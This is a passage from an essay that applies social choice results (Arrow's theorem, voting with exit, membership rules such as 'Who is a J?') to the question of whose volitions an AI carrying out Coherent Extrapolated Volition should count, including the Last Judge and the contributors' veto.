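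A more attractive way to get the same guarantee is to let the base add members but never remove them, as in the model by Barberà and colleagues. Each change then makes the base larger, so it can't return to an earlier one no matter how much the newcomers change everyone's minds. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their own framework to cases where some changes are impossible. Majority preferences could still run in circles at a single base, which would need separate treatment, perhaps a rule for choosing when the majority has no consistent ranking. A mistaken admission would also be permanent, which was Yudkowsky's worry about including mammals from the start.

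### Whether patient voters would get there

The axioms describe where a group should settle if its members look ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues also build a game to show that voters would settle there. Members make proposals, vote on them one by one, and add up their payoffs over an unlimited future. If the members are patient enough, the group moves to one of its stable destinations in a single step and stays there.

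This result requires each player to have one payoff function for all time, so as it stands it doesn't apply to people whose volitions depend on the base. You could try to extend it to them by treating Ann-in-*H* and Ann-in-*C* as two different players. That looks promising because the votes in each period depend on comparisons made from the present state, but the extension would need its own proof.

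In the game, everybody also receives nothing in any period when a change happens. Without that loss, Acemoglu and colleagues have examples in which there is no equilibrium without randomization, or the equilibrium cycles. People in a real club lose something when it reorganizes, but an extrapolation run on a computer has no such loss unless the designer adds one. On the other hand, if nobody lives through the intermediate rounds, it is natural to assume that members care only about the final outcome. The axioms describe members with this attitude, but in the game it arises only if members are patient.

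### Members who expect to change their minds

In the example with mammals, base *C* led to *M*. The chimpanzees' votes probably don't explain this, because chimpanzees are far too few to change a majority vote among billions of humans unless it is nearly tied. If human volitions stayed fixed, most humans would still rank *M* last after admitting chimpanzees, so *C* would be stable and *H* would move there. *C* can lead to *M* only if living with chimpanzees changes many humans' minds.

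The members of *H* might respond to that prospect in different ways.

| What most members of *H* do | Where *H* ends up |
|---|---|
| Expect their volitions to stay the same | *C* |
| Expect to change, and judge *M* by the volitions they have now | *H* |
| Expect to change, and judge *M* by the volitions they would have there | *M* |

The recursive method gives an answer in each case, because it needs only a list of which bases beat which others at *H*. It doesn't show how the members of *H* should draw up that list. In the clubs that Acemoglu and colleagues study, members worry that the people they empower can't promise to stop at one reform, whereas the members of *H* can't trust themselves to stop.

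Judging by present volitions has some merit. If you knew that a drug would make you want more of it, your future satisfaction with it wouldn't be a good reason to take it. But if people would change their minds because they had come to understand mammals better, it would be silly to keep chimpanzees out to avoid gaining that understanding. If the members of *H* are already fully informed, only affection, habit or the wish for approval could still change them, and the case for resisting those changes is stronger. Since CEV gives people a say over how they are extrapolated, the members of *H* could use the volitions they have in *H* to decide which changes to trust.

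Expecting a later vote can also stop members from making a change that most of them want. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse an elite club with a queue like Roberts's, in which everyone wants to belong and, once in, wants as few other members as possible. Changing the membership takes the votes of more than half the members. A club of two is stable, because the second member won't vote to leave. In a club of three, the first two vote out the third. In a club of four, the first three would all like to drop the fourth, but the third knows the first two would then vote her out, so the club stays at four.

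The same reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If eight billion people were this selfish and stood in a queue, about 4.3 billion of them (2 to the power 32) would expel the rest and then expel no one else.

Now suppose that living in a club of three makes people kinder, so that the first two would no longer vote out the third. The third member of the club of four then joins the first two in voting out the fourth, because she no longer risks being voted out next. The fourth member was safe only because the others expected to remain selfish. So a base whose members expect to become kinder isn't necessarily safer for the people they would like to remove today.

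Acemoglu and colleagues show that looking ahead never makes a state unstable if its winning coalitions would be content to stay there without looking ahead. It can only add stable states, such as the elite club of four or the base of living humans. An AI that asked members to look ahead might therefore find more self-endorsing bases than one that asked them about a single step. Some of the extra bases would last only because their members feared what a first change would lead to.

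CEV may have a remedy for that fear, because the base can rewrite the rules as well as the membership. Acemoglu and colleagues consider groups that also choose how many votes any later change will take. If preferences are fixed, looking ahead then adds no stable states, because members who want one reform but fear the next can adopt the first and require unanimity for anything further. The members of *H* could likewise admit the chimpanzees and let any single member veto admitting the other mammals. Even if the chimpanzees' company changed most people's minds, *M* would stay out as long as one person among billions still objected.

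Yudkowsky might well object to this remedy, because he wanted a strong enough win to be able to replace the rules outright. If such a win could also remove the veto, the members of *H* would again have to ask how many of them would change their minds.

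## Results that depend on members being able to leave

*Exit* is a member's power to leave the group and take a known outside payoff, as when a club member resigns. It protects her however the others vote. Unlike the results about looking ahead, some theorems assume that members can exit. These are harder to apply to people who must live with whatever a superintelligent AI does.

### The floor under each member

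Suppose the chess club is worth 2 to Ann and an evening at home is worth 0. Dora's arrival would lower the club's value to Ann by 1, and Emil's would lower it by 5. If only Dora joins, the club is still worth 1 to Ann, so she stays. If only Emil joins, it is worth −3, so she goes home. The majority can make the club worse for Ann, but she never ends up with less than 0 because she can leave.

This floor restrains the majority only if the others want Ann to stay. If she owns the chess sets, Ben and Carla may turn Emil away to keep her. But if they would rather she left, they can get rid of her by admitting Emil.

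### Why exit leads to unanimity

Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2004), in *Stability and Voting by Committees with Exit*, asked how a society should admit candidates when its founders may walk out afterwards. They assume four things about each founder:

1. She is never indifferent between two different societies that both include her.
2. She is indifferent among all societies that don't include her.
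3. Being the only member is at least as good for her as being outside, and no larger society that includes her is exactly as good as being outside.
4. She would rather stay in the founding group than leave it.

They also assume that each other person is either good or bad for her, meaning that adding that person either always improves a society she belongs to or always makes it worse.

The rule must be *strategy-proof*, meaning that no founder can gain by misreporting her preferences. It must be *stable*, meaning that nobody who stays would rather leave and nobody who left would rather be back. It must also admit every candidate all the founders like and none they all dislike. With two or more founders and at least one candidate, exactly one rule meets these conditions. Under that rule, every founder stays, and a candidate gets in only if every founder likes them.

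Berga and colleagues first show that no founder ever leaves, then use the threat to leave near the end of the proof. Suppose Emil could get in without the vote of Ann, a founder. Ann might prefer no club to any club with Emil in it. Emil would then get in and Ann would still be a member, but she'd rather be out, so the rule wouldn't be stable. A stable rule must therefore give Ann a veto over Emil and, by the same argument, give every founder a veto over every candidate.

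Ann also gets a veto over Dora, whom she could put up with, because if founders could veto only the candidates who would drive them out, Ann could pretend that Dora was one of them. Berga and colleagues rely here on a 1991 theorem by Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou about a model in which founders can't leave. In that model, a strategy-proof rule can take account of whether each founder wants a candidate, but not how much. It may admit candidates by majority, by a single vote, or by the consent of some named group, but once founders can leave, it must require unanimity.

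Berga and colleagues also examine the two requirements of stability separately for rules that count votes in this way. If a rule only has to ensure that nobody who left wants to come back, the founders can still admit candidates by majority. If it only has to ensure that nobody who stayed wants to leave, candidates need unanimous support. The vetoes therefore come from the power to leave, not the right to return.

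Exit can also stop a group from ever settling. Berga and colleagues give an example that violates the fourth assumption, with three founders, here called Ann, Ben and Carla. Each gets 0 outside the group and 1 for being a member, plus an amount for each fellow member. Ann gets 10 for Carla and −5 for Ben. Ben gets 10 for Ann and −5 for Carla. Carla gets 2 for Ben and −5 for Ann.

| Present members | Who moves | What they get by staying put | What they get by moving |
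|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carla | Carla leaves | −2 | 0 |
| Ann, Ben | Ann leaves | −4 | 0 |
| Ben | Carla joins | 0 | 3 |
| Ben, Carla | Ben leaves | −4 | 0 |
| Carla | Ann joins | 0 | 11 |
| Ann, Carla | Carla leaves | −4 | 0 |
| Ann | Ben joins | 0 | 11 |

After the last row, Ann and Ben are together again and the cycle repeats, though nobody has changed their mind about anyone. If the three couldn't leave, they would remain a group, with Carla unhappy in it. A base whose members can't leave at least avoids this kind of cycle.

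### Choosing a policy and a membership together

A political party that takes a position on abortion may lose members over it. In *On Societies Choosing Social Outcomes, and their Memberships*, Bergantiños, Massó and Neme (2017) therefore have a society choose an outcome together with the set of members who remain. They assume that anyone who ends up outside doesn't care about the outcome or who is left.

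The rule must be strategy-proof and must pick a pair that everyone ranks top, if there is one. It also must not change its choice when someone who is outside either way reports different preferences. With at least three possible outcomes, only *serial dictator* rules meet these requirements. Under these rules, the first person in a fixed order gets her favourite pair, including her choice of who else stays. If she most wants to be outside, the next person chooses among the pairs that leave the first person out, and so on.

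The second person gets to decide only because the first is assumed not to care what happens in the society once she is outside it. Without that assumption, Bergantiños and colleagues point out, a more general theorem would apply directly and one dictator would decide everything. Even with the assumption, members have no right to leave, because a dictator can keep them in the society against their will.

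Their companion paper, which has the same main title, is more hopeful. There Bergantiños and colleagues assume that everybody's preferences are already known, as they might be to an AI that computes volitions from people's minds. They look for rules with two properties:

- *Internal stability* means that no remaining member would rather leave.
- *Consistency* means that if the remaining members applied the rule again, they would get the same result. This is close to self-endorsement, for a group that can only shrink.

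They show that approval voting can have both properties if it is adapted properly. In the plain version, people approve every pair they prefer to being outside, and the pair with the most approvals wins. This can make someone a member against her will. If Ann doesn't want to be in any club, but the only pair that Ben and Carla approve includes her, that pair wins. Two other rules, plurality voting and the Borda count (which gives points for each place in a ranking), fail consistency because the original choice may have depended on the preferences of people who have since left.

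Internal stability compares staying with leaving while the outcome remains the same. In this model, it guarantees each member a minimum level of welfare, because outsiders don't care what the outcome is. Without that indifference, the condition still makes sense but protects members much less. Ann could prefer having a vote to not having one under the same policy, and still find the policy dreadful.

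### Drift when people come and go

Exit also affects who votes next time. *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations* (Gieczewski 2021) models cities, trade unions and other groups that people can freely join and leave. As described in an earlier version (Gieczewski 2020), each person in the model has a favourite policy between −1 and 1. The members vote on a policy, and then everyone decides whether to be a member under it. Membership is worth less to a person the further the policy is from their favourite, and being outside is worth 0.

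Suppose people join if the policy is within 0.3 of their favourite, and favourites are most common at 0 and become steadily rarer towards both ends. A policy of 0.5 attracts people whose favourites lie between 0.2 and 0.8. More of them are near 0.2 than near 0.8, so the median member wants about 0.42. That policy attracts slightly different members, whose median favourite is about 0.34. If nobody looks ahead, the policy keeps moving towards 0.

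Members who look ahead may take smaller steps, but Gieczewski shows that they still don't stop early, provided the median member gets her way at each vote. But in the models of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, patient members can stop at a policy because they fear the next one. Gieczewski attributes the difference to the policies available. Acemoglu and colleagues allow only a finite list, so a group may have to choose between a big step and none, while Gieczewski's members can always take a smaller step.

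In the first step of this argument, the outside payoff determines who the members are. If everybody always preferred to be in, the same people would vote each time, and the policy would go straight to their median member's favourite and stay there. A base of all living humans that nobody can leave resembles this case as long as volitions stay fixed, so preventing exit removes this source of drift.

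Roberts's theorem is also easier to apply when members can't leave. It requires people further back in the queue to gain strictly more from a larger club than people ahead of them. Exit breaks conditions like this because someone who would leave under either of two policies gets 0 from both, and so has no preference between them.

Gieczewski extends the drift result to organizations that control who gets in, such as a country with an immigration policy. The drift happens there because members can't have the policy they want without handing power to different people. The members of a base needn't face that problem, because they could tell the AI to look after chimpanzees without giving chimpanzees a vote. If they had to do both or neither, the drift could return even if no one could leave.

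### What leaving would mean for an extrapolated volition

When Ann resigns from the chess club, she gives up her vote, gets away from Emil, and spends the evening at home. Her extrapolated self might also ask not to be counted, perhaps because she thinks nobody should have a say over other people's lives, and an AI could allow that. But the actual Ann would still live in the world that the rest of the base chose, so she would give up her vote without escaping the group's decisions.

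Withdrawing from a base doesn't give Ann the independent outside payoff these theorems require, because what she gets as an outsider still depends on what the insiders decide. This violates the second assumption in Berga and colleagues' theorem and the matching assumption in both papers on outcomes and memberships. The theorems' conclusions don't apply here unless something else guarantees members a minimum payoff.

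Withdrawal could also make the base worse for those who remain. Gieczewski and Kosterina (2024), in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, model a group that must decide when to abandon an experiment. Bad results make everyone more pessimistic, but they also drive out the conservative members, who would have been the first to stop. Under some conditions the group carries on forever as the evidence against the experiment mounts. An AI that honoured requests not to be counted might lose its most cautious voices in the same way. (They would have less reason to go than a club member does, since they'd still be living in the experiment.)

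Many voting results don't depend on members being able to leave. Members can't leave in the model by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, and Acemoglu and colleagues give everyone a payoff in every state, including people with no power there. The fact that members can't leave a base is therefore not a reason to reject applying these results to it, though there may be other reasons.

A designer could try to create a floor, but would have to decide how high to put it. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 describes a floor that is too low. Nick Bostrom proposed settling disagreements by bargaining in an imaginary parliament, with a randomly chosen delegate becoming dictator as the fallback. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this fallback can be worse than nothing. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible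 dictator would create heaven, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. She would do better to accept a deal that gives her nothing, worth 0, and gives the 1% the entire future. Everybody gets at least their fallback in that deal, so a floor is only as good as the alternative it is based on. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point.

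CEV already has some protection for minorities, since it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects that even a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals would prevail if the rest of humanity didn't much want the cruelty. But on the same page he also considers a case where 90% of people would enjoy being God-Emperors so much that they'd override even a strong minority.

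The base as a whole also has a way out. If extrapolation shows that people would not want the AI to act on their volitions, Yudkowsky intends it to replace itself with something they would want, or shut down. This doesn't give Ann a way out if everyone else wants the AI to go ahead.

### The Last Judge

The Last Judge can only say yes or no to the extrapolated outcome. Yudkowsky would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded for the role, because he thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies us. He imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most abolitionists among them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers can't learn anything that would tempt them to adjust the result.

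If the judge says no, the world is left without the AI, so the judge will approve only outcomes they consider at least as good as that. But if an outcome is good for nearly everyone and ruins Ann's life, the judge protects her only if they would give up everyone else's gains for her sake. Yudkowsky describes a similar dilemma, in which future humanity might decide that infants are free to follow their own infant wishes and never grow into people. The judge would see the weeping parents, read the philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether this was a reason to shut down the AI.

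In Berga and colleagues' terms, the judge is like one founder with a veto. Their unanimity result would require a veto for every member of the base, which would almost certainly stop the project. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%. A veto also has a much broader effect than exit, because a judge who says no ends the project for everybody, while the club carries on without Ann when she resigns.

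### The contributors' check

On Arbital, Yudkowsky would let the project's contributors reject the result for everyone, weighting each by how much they contributed. The AI first removes any thought that the fallback, or starting the project again, might suit them better. This stops the contributors from using the veto to bargain, by rejecting a decent result in the hope of a nicer one. They can only judge whether the result is too horrible to allow.

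The floor protects the contributors as a group, but not an individual contributor whom the others outvote. It protects people outside the project only to the extent that the contributors care about them. Yudkowsky defends the arrangement by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run an AI if they would regret having built it. This is a form of argument from exit, since the contributors could have chosen not to take part.

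If the answer is no, the AI uses the fallback base, which excludes the uncaring decision processes. The result should be kinder to outsiders, but this isn't guaranteed. Anyone whose decision processes the AI discards loses influence and gets no outside payoff in return. Berga and colleagues' result applies to the whole procedure only in a trivial form, with the contributors treated as a single founder whose consent is always necessary.

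Other people do have a kind of exit before the AI runs, because they can withdraw their political support. Arbital gives this as a reason to count living humans rather than every sapient being in the universe. A commenter there suggests giving each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. The commenter argues that equal weights wouldn't do this, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

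This proposal would restore the floor from Bergantiños and colleagues' companion paper, but only for people who can cause trouble. Yudkowsky also counts people who can't, such as infants and uncontacted tribes. The threat of trouble stops working once the AI is running, so anyone relying on it would need to settle terms beforehand that couldn't be revoked in later rounds.

### A separate volition for everyone

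The most direct substitute for exit is to give each person their own extrapolation and their own part of the world. If nobody else could interfere with Ann's share, she would have a real outside payoff. She could join a common project, see how it went and leave, as people do in Gieczewski's cities. Any arrangement she stayed in would have to be at least as good for her as relying on her own share.

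Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating each person separately as a starting point, though he thinks it might make sense as a final arrangement. He calls the move from a collective procedure to an individual one "a one-way hatch". Separately extrapolated people could not rewrite the rules that divide them up and govern how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

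Berga and colleagues' theorem suggests why the hatch would be so hard to reopen. If everyone can insist on keeping what they have, changing everyone's rules requires everyone's consent. "One-way" may be slightly too strong, since people could in principle all agree to merge, but with billions of vetoes they probably never would. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum therefore also creates the permanence that worries Yudkowsky.

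His argument is less convincing in the other direction. A collective procedure can let people leave, but it may never do so. The majority would have to give up power over dissenters, and it may be especially reluctant to release the people who most need to leave. Yudkowsky accepts this risk and suspects most extrapolated people would want to keep some power to affect one another without consent.

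He also asks who would count as an individual. The volition of a six-month-old, extrapolated by itself, might not include growing into an adult. An AI that followed that volition faithfully could turn the infant into something very clever that never became a human being. The infant would have full control over its share of the world, and its parents could not intervene.

Private shares raise a further problem for anyone created inside them. The selfish majority described on Arbital would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. If Fred can leave everyone else for a part of the world where nobody can interfere, he can create such people there, and they will be unable to get away from him. Preventing this would take a rule that applied inside every share, and somebody would have to decide whom it protected.

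## Impossibility theorems and strategic voting

A base whose members can't leave has to turn all their wishes into one set of instructions for the AI. Even if extrapolation gave every member a clear and consistent ranking of the options, there might be no acceptable way to combine the rankings. The best-known theorems in social choice theory are about this problem, which arises even when a group's membership never changes.

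### Arrow's theorem at a fixed base

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are the base, and they can stay as they are, add chimpanzees, or add all mammals.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Stay | Chimpanzees | All mammals |
| Ben | Chimpanzees | All mammals | Stay |
| Carla | All mammals | Stay | Chimpanzees |

Carla thinks it's arbitrary to favour chimpanzees over other mammals, so she would rather add nobody than add only chimpanzees. Each person's ranking makes sense by itself, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Ann and Carla prefer adding nobody to adding chimpanzees, Ann and Ben prefer adding chimpanzees to adding all mammals, and Ben and Carla prefer adding all mammals to adding nobody.

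Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that replacing majority rule with something cleverer doesn't get rid of the difficulty. His theorem is about methods that take a ranking from each member of a fixed group and return one ranking for the group, with ties allowed. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives a compact modern statement, with four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method returns a group ranking whatever rankings the members have.
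- *Unanimity*: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose strict preferences the group adopts whatever everybody else wants.

No method meets all four conditions when there are at least two members and three options. The theorem doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to admit chimpanzees, and majority rule handles that case well. But with two candidates there are four possible bases, which is enough options for the theorem to apply.

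Arrow's theorem doesn't depend on where the rankings come from. Once we fix the base *B*, the AI has one ranking *R*(*i*, *B*) for each member *i*, and together these form an ordinary *profile*, a list with one ranking per person. Ann might rank the options differently in another base, but that ranking belongs to another profile. So the theorem applies to the method used at *B* just as it would to a club whose membership never changed, even though members' volitions depend on who is in the base.

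A designer might use a different method at each base. If every method met the first three conditions, every base with two or more members would have a dictator, though not necessarily the same person each time. Each dictator would choose the next base and so determine who the next dictator is.

Arrow also assumes that each member's own ranking is consistent. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help this person is to offer all three toppings at once and see which they pick. This works less well for a group. If the AI asks Ann, Ben and Carla to choose from the full list, their first choices tie, and whoever writes the list can decide the winner by leaving one option off. Staying wins without "all mammals", all mammals win without chimpanzees, and chimpanzees win without the option of staying.

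### Would one profile be enough?

An AI carrying out CEV would extrapolate the people who exist, so it might seem not to need a method that works for every possible profile. Independence of irrelevant alternatives restricts how a method's results for different profiles can relate to each other, so if there is only ever one profile, every method satisfies it.

The economist Paul Samuelson made this sort of objection to Arrow in 1967. Other theorists answered it by proving impossibility theorems for a single profile. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, credit the first of these to several papers from 1976 onwards, including one by Parks and one by Kemp and Ng. These theorems usually replace independence with *neutrality*, which requires that if each person ranks *w* against *z* the same way they rank *x* against *y*, the group must do so too.

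Feldman and Serrano give a short proof of a version for two people. In this example, Ann and Ben are the base, and they can add Dora, Emil or nobody. Ann ranks Dora first, Emil second and nobody last. Ben ranks nobody first, Dora second and Emil last. The proof assumes that the group has a complete and consistent ranking, that the group is neutral, and that it prefers one option to another whenever somebody does and nobody prefers the reverse.

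1. Both prefer Dora to Emil, so the group does too.
2. Ann prefers Dora to nobody, and Ben disagrees. If the group sides with Ann, neutrality makes it side with her whenever the two of them disagree, so she's a dictator.
3. If the group sides with Ben, he's the dictator for the same reason.
4. If the group ranks Dora and nobody equally, then nobody must rank above Emil, because Dora does. But Ann prefers Emil to nobody, so the group has now sided with Ben in a disagreement, and neutrality makes him the dictator after all.

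The proof relies on Ann and Ben agreeing about one pair of options and disagreeing about the other two pairs. Feldman and Serrano call this *simple diversity*, and without it majority rule may work well.

With more people, simple diversity isn't enough for an impossibility. In one of Feldman and Serrano's examples, three people rank four options as *abcd*, *cabd* and *acdb*. Majority rule gives *acbd*, with no cycle and no dictator. Feldman and Serrano strengthen both neutrality and the diversity condition to get an impossibility for larger groups. So whether a single-profile theorem applies to a base depends partly on how varied its members' disagreements remain after extrapolation. I expect plenty of variety among billions of people choosing between many possible bases, but the theorem could fail to apply if idealization removed most disagreements.

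"Dictator" also means less when there is only one profile. Feldman and Serrano point out that, by definition, everyone is a dictator if they all have the same preferences, and a person who is indifferent between all the options is a dictator too. It's alarming if two people often disagree and the same one wins every time, but among eight billion people, somebody may just happen to agree with the result.

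CEV also doesn't satisfy neutrality, and wasn't meant to. The same level of support counts for more when it is for preventing something than when it is for causing it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, our far-future selves will very probably value cheesecake greatly, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

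Samuelson thought neutrality was "monstrously 'unreasonable'". As Feldman and Serrano retell his example, two people share a box of 100 chocolates, and each wants to eat them all. Suppose the first person has all 100, and we think it would be better to give one chocolate to the second. The first person prefers the old division and the second prefers the new one. They disagree in the same way about every further transfer, so neutrality requires us to keep transferring chocolates until the second person has the whole box. Feldman and Serrano reply that the group could rank all the divisions equally, and that majority voting is neutral too. Any procedure that counts preferences without weighing them is also neutral.

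A designer can't rely on there being only one profile anyway. Yudkowsky says the programmers have a duty not to tinker with CEV once it is running, so they must write the method before they know what people's volitions are. The method therefore has to work for any profile that might turn up, which is close to Arrow's first condition. CEV could also produce several profiles for the same people, because those people can rewrite how the AI extrapolates them. We wouldn't expect a rewrite that changed only their opinions of Emil to reverse the group's preference between Dora and nobody, and that expectation is Arrow's independence condition again.

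### How strongly people feel

Arrow's framework uses rankings, which don't record how strong each preference is. In CEV, a strong preference of a few people can outweigh a weak one of many, and Yudkowsky would give more weight to wishes backed by "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". CEV can avoid Arrow's theorem this way, but only if the AI can compare how strongly different people feel.

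To see why, put some made-up numbers on Ann's and Ben's preferences from the last example and add them up.

| | Dora | Emil | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total with Ben's numbers tripled | 16 | 6 | 18 |

Dora wins in the first total and nobody wins in the second. Tripling Ben's numbers doesn't change what he would choose, even between gambles. If all we know about Ben is what he would choose, both sets of numbers describe him equally well, so there's no fact about which total is right. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's conclusion still holds when a method can use such numbers but can't compare them between people.

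People often compare how strongly they and others want things. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines bringing juice to two people who don't like any of the same kinds. He suggests finding a juice that one of them likes and the other is "meh" about, then flipping a coin to decide who wins. An AI that understood human brains in detail could presumably make these comparisons better than a person could. But somebody would have to decide which feature of a brain counts as the strength of a preference, and extrapolated minds might differ far more than the people they came from. It isn't obvious how to compare a human's wish for solitude with a chimpanzee's wish for company after both have had the equivalent of decades to think.

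The parliamentary model that Arbital mentions gives each participant the same limited amount of influence, which they can concentrate on the decisions they care about most. This avoids measuring feelings by stipulating how they compare between people, but it also makes unrelated questions affect each other. Suppose Ann has ten points and spends them all in favour of chimpanzees, while Ben spends seven against. The chimpanzees get in. If someone then proposes dolphins too, and Ann cares about them just as much, she spends five points on each. Ben's seven now keep the chimpanzees out, although nobody has changed their mind about chimpanzees.

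### Disagreements that fit on a line

Majority rule works if everybody's ranking is *single-peaked*, meaning that we can arrange the options on one line so that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of people and no ties, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Requiring single-peaked rankings avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up unrestricted domain.

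When there are three options, the one in the middle of the line can't be anybody's last choice. In the first table of this section, each option is somebody's last choice, so the options can't be arranged on such a line. Even the order that looks natural, from narrow to wide (staying, chimpanzees, all mammals), fails because Carla considers the middle option arbitrary and ranks it last.

Deliberation might help if it led people to agree on what the line is, even if they still disagreed about where on it to be. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) found that people's rankings in deliberative polls came closer to fitting a single line after discussion, especially on issues to which they had paid little attention before. But in computer simulations by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021), deliberation tended to create majority cycles when participants were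 strongly biased towards their own opinions. The designer partly chooses how much weight an extrapolated person gives to her own opinion, so the same people could end up with a cycle under one extrapolation but not another.

Majority preferences may form a cycle even when almost everyone's ranking fits on a line. Suppose 49% of a base has Ann's ranking, 49% has Ben's, and 2% has Carla's. Then 51% prefers staying to chimpanzees, 98% prefers chimpanzees to all mammals, and 51% prefers all mammals to staying. The 2% is enough to produce a cycle because the rest are evenly divided between Ann's ranking and Ben's.

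This is also the only point where membership dependence could help with Arrow's theorem. If living and arguing together leads the members of a base to arrange the options along one line, majority rule will work within that base. But members of another base may settle on a different line, and single-peaked rankings within each base don't prevent a cycle between bases. Many choices about membership also have no natural line or queue.

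### Acting only where people agree

Arrow's theorem assumes that the group must rank every pair of options, but CEV can leave questions such as pizza toppings undecided and act only where people agree. If extrapolation found no agreement about anything, Yudkowsky would suspect a mistake in how extrapolation was defined.

Giving up completeness does avoid the theorem. The group could prefer one option to another only when every member does, and otherwise leave the two unranked. This preference is never cyclic, it treats each pair independently, and nobody is a dictator. But it would leave the AI with very little to do, because a single person who objected to including chimpanzees would leave that question open.

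CEV requires less than unanimity, so cycles are possible again. Suppose there are twenty options and twenty equally large groups of people. The first group ranks the options from 1 to 20. The second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Then 95% of people prefer option 1 to option 2, 95% prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on, but 95% also prefer option 20 to option 1. A higher threshold only means that a cycle needs more options, and there are plenty of possible bases. Extrapolated volitions are unlikely to form such a cycle, but a high threshold doesn't rule it out.

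### Theorems about who belongs

Some theorems concern membership directly. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, asked how a society should decide which of its members belong to some group, such as Jews or Sikhs. Each person names the people they think belong, possibly including themselves, and a rule turns all these lists into one. Kasher and Rubinstein impose five conditions:

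- *Consensus*: if everyone agrees about whether a person belongs, the rule follows them.
- *Symmetry*: if two people's opinions, and everyone's opinions of them, match exactly, both are in or both are out.
- *Monotonicity*: someone who is in doesn't lose their place because another person changes their mind in their favour, and the same holds in reverse for someone who is out.
- *Independence*: whether Dora is in depends only on what people think of her and on which other people are in.
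- *The liberal principle*: if anyone considers themselves a member, the group can't be empty, and if anyone considers themselves a non-member, it can't include everyone.

Only one rule meets all five conditions, and under it you belong if and only if you think you do. Sung and Dimitrov (2005) later showed in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* that three of the conditions are enough to single out this rule.

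The liberal principle looks much weaker than the conclusion because it applies only when the rule would otherwise include nobody or everybody. Kasher and Rubinstein's proof uses the other conditions to extend it. Suppose Dora thinks she belongs but the rule leaves her out.

1. By monotonicity, the rule still leaves her out if everyone else turns against her. Let *M* be the people who are in at that point.
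2. Now imagine that Dora and the members of *M* each name only themselves, and that everybody else names no one. By consensus, everybody else is out.
3. By symmetry, Dora and the members of *M* are all in or all out. By the liberal principle they can't all be out, so Dora is in.
4. But the opinions about Dora are the same as in step 1, and so is the set of other people who are in. By independence, she should still be out, which is a contradiction.

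Self-designation would admit to the base anyone who, once extrapolated, would want a place in it. The AI would have to extrapolate the chimpanzees to find out whether they would, so they'd have a say about their own membership before they were members. One of Yudkowsky's reasons on Arbital for not counting every sapient being in the universe is that large numbers of them might have volitions as alien as a parasitic wasp's. Self-designation would admit any of those beings that would want a place.

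These theorems assume that opinions are fixed before the rule is applied. This works for a single round, since the AI can use the opinions people have at the present base, but by the next round those opinions may change. If they stay fixed, self-designation settles immediately, because nobody's view of themselves changes. But suppose Ben wants a place in the base whenever he lacks one and stops wanting it once he has it. Self-designation then alternates forever between adding Ben and removing him.

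Kasher and Rubinstein also have a result closer to Arrow's. Suppose that when everyone thinks at least one person belongs and at least one doesn't, the rule must include someone and exclude someone. Suppose too that whether a person belongs depends only on opinions about that person. Then any rule that follows consensus is a dictatorship. Majority rule can fail the first condition. If Ann names herself and Ben, Ben names Ann and Carla, and Carla names Ben and herself, each has two votes, so everyone is in, although all three thought somebody should be out. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, gives a direct proof of the general result.

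An AI could easily avoid this theorem. It needs at least one person in the base, but it doesn't have to exclude anyone just because every member would exclude someone. It could admit each person whom at least one member names. If every member names somebody, the base is never empty, and the rule follows consensus, judges each candidate separately and has no dictator. This rule is very permissive, but it shows that the impossibility depends on requiring that somebody be left out.

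### Between self-designation and majority rule

In *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, Samet and Schmeidler (1998) found a family of rules that give each person's opinion of themselves extra weight. Each rule has a number *s*, and your view of whether you belong prevails if at least *s* people, including you, share it. In a club of five, *s* = 1 is self-designation and *s* = 3 is simple majority. With *s* = 2, Emil's view prevails if at least one of the other four shares it, whether he wants to be in or out.

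These are the only rules that satisfy four conditions. Extra votes for people never cause anyone to lose their place. Each person's result depends only on opinions about that person. Swapping names makes no difference. The outcome is the same whether people vote on who is in or who is out, which Samet and Schmeidler call *duality*.

CEV would probably violate duality. If admitting chimpanzees takes more agreement than keeping them out, the AI will get different answers when it applies the same threshold to "who should be in?" and "who should be out?" So the theorem doesn't force CEV to use one of these rules.

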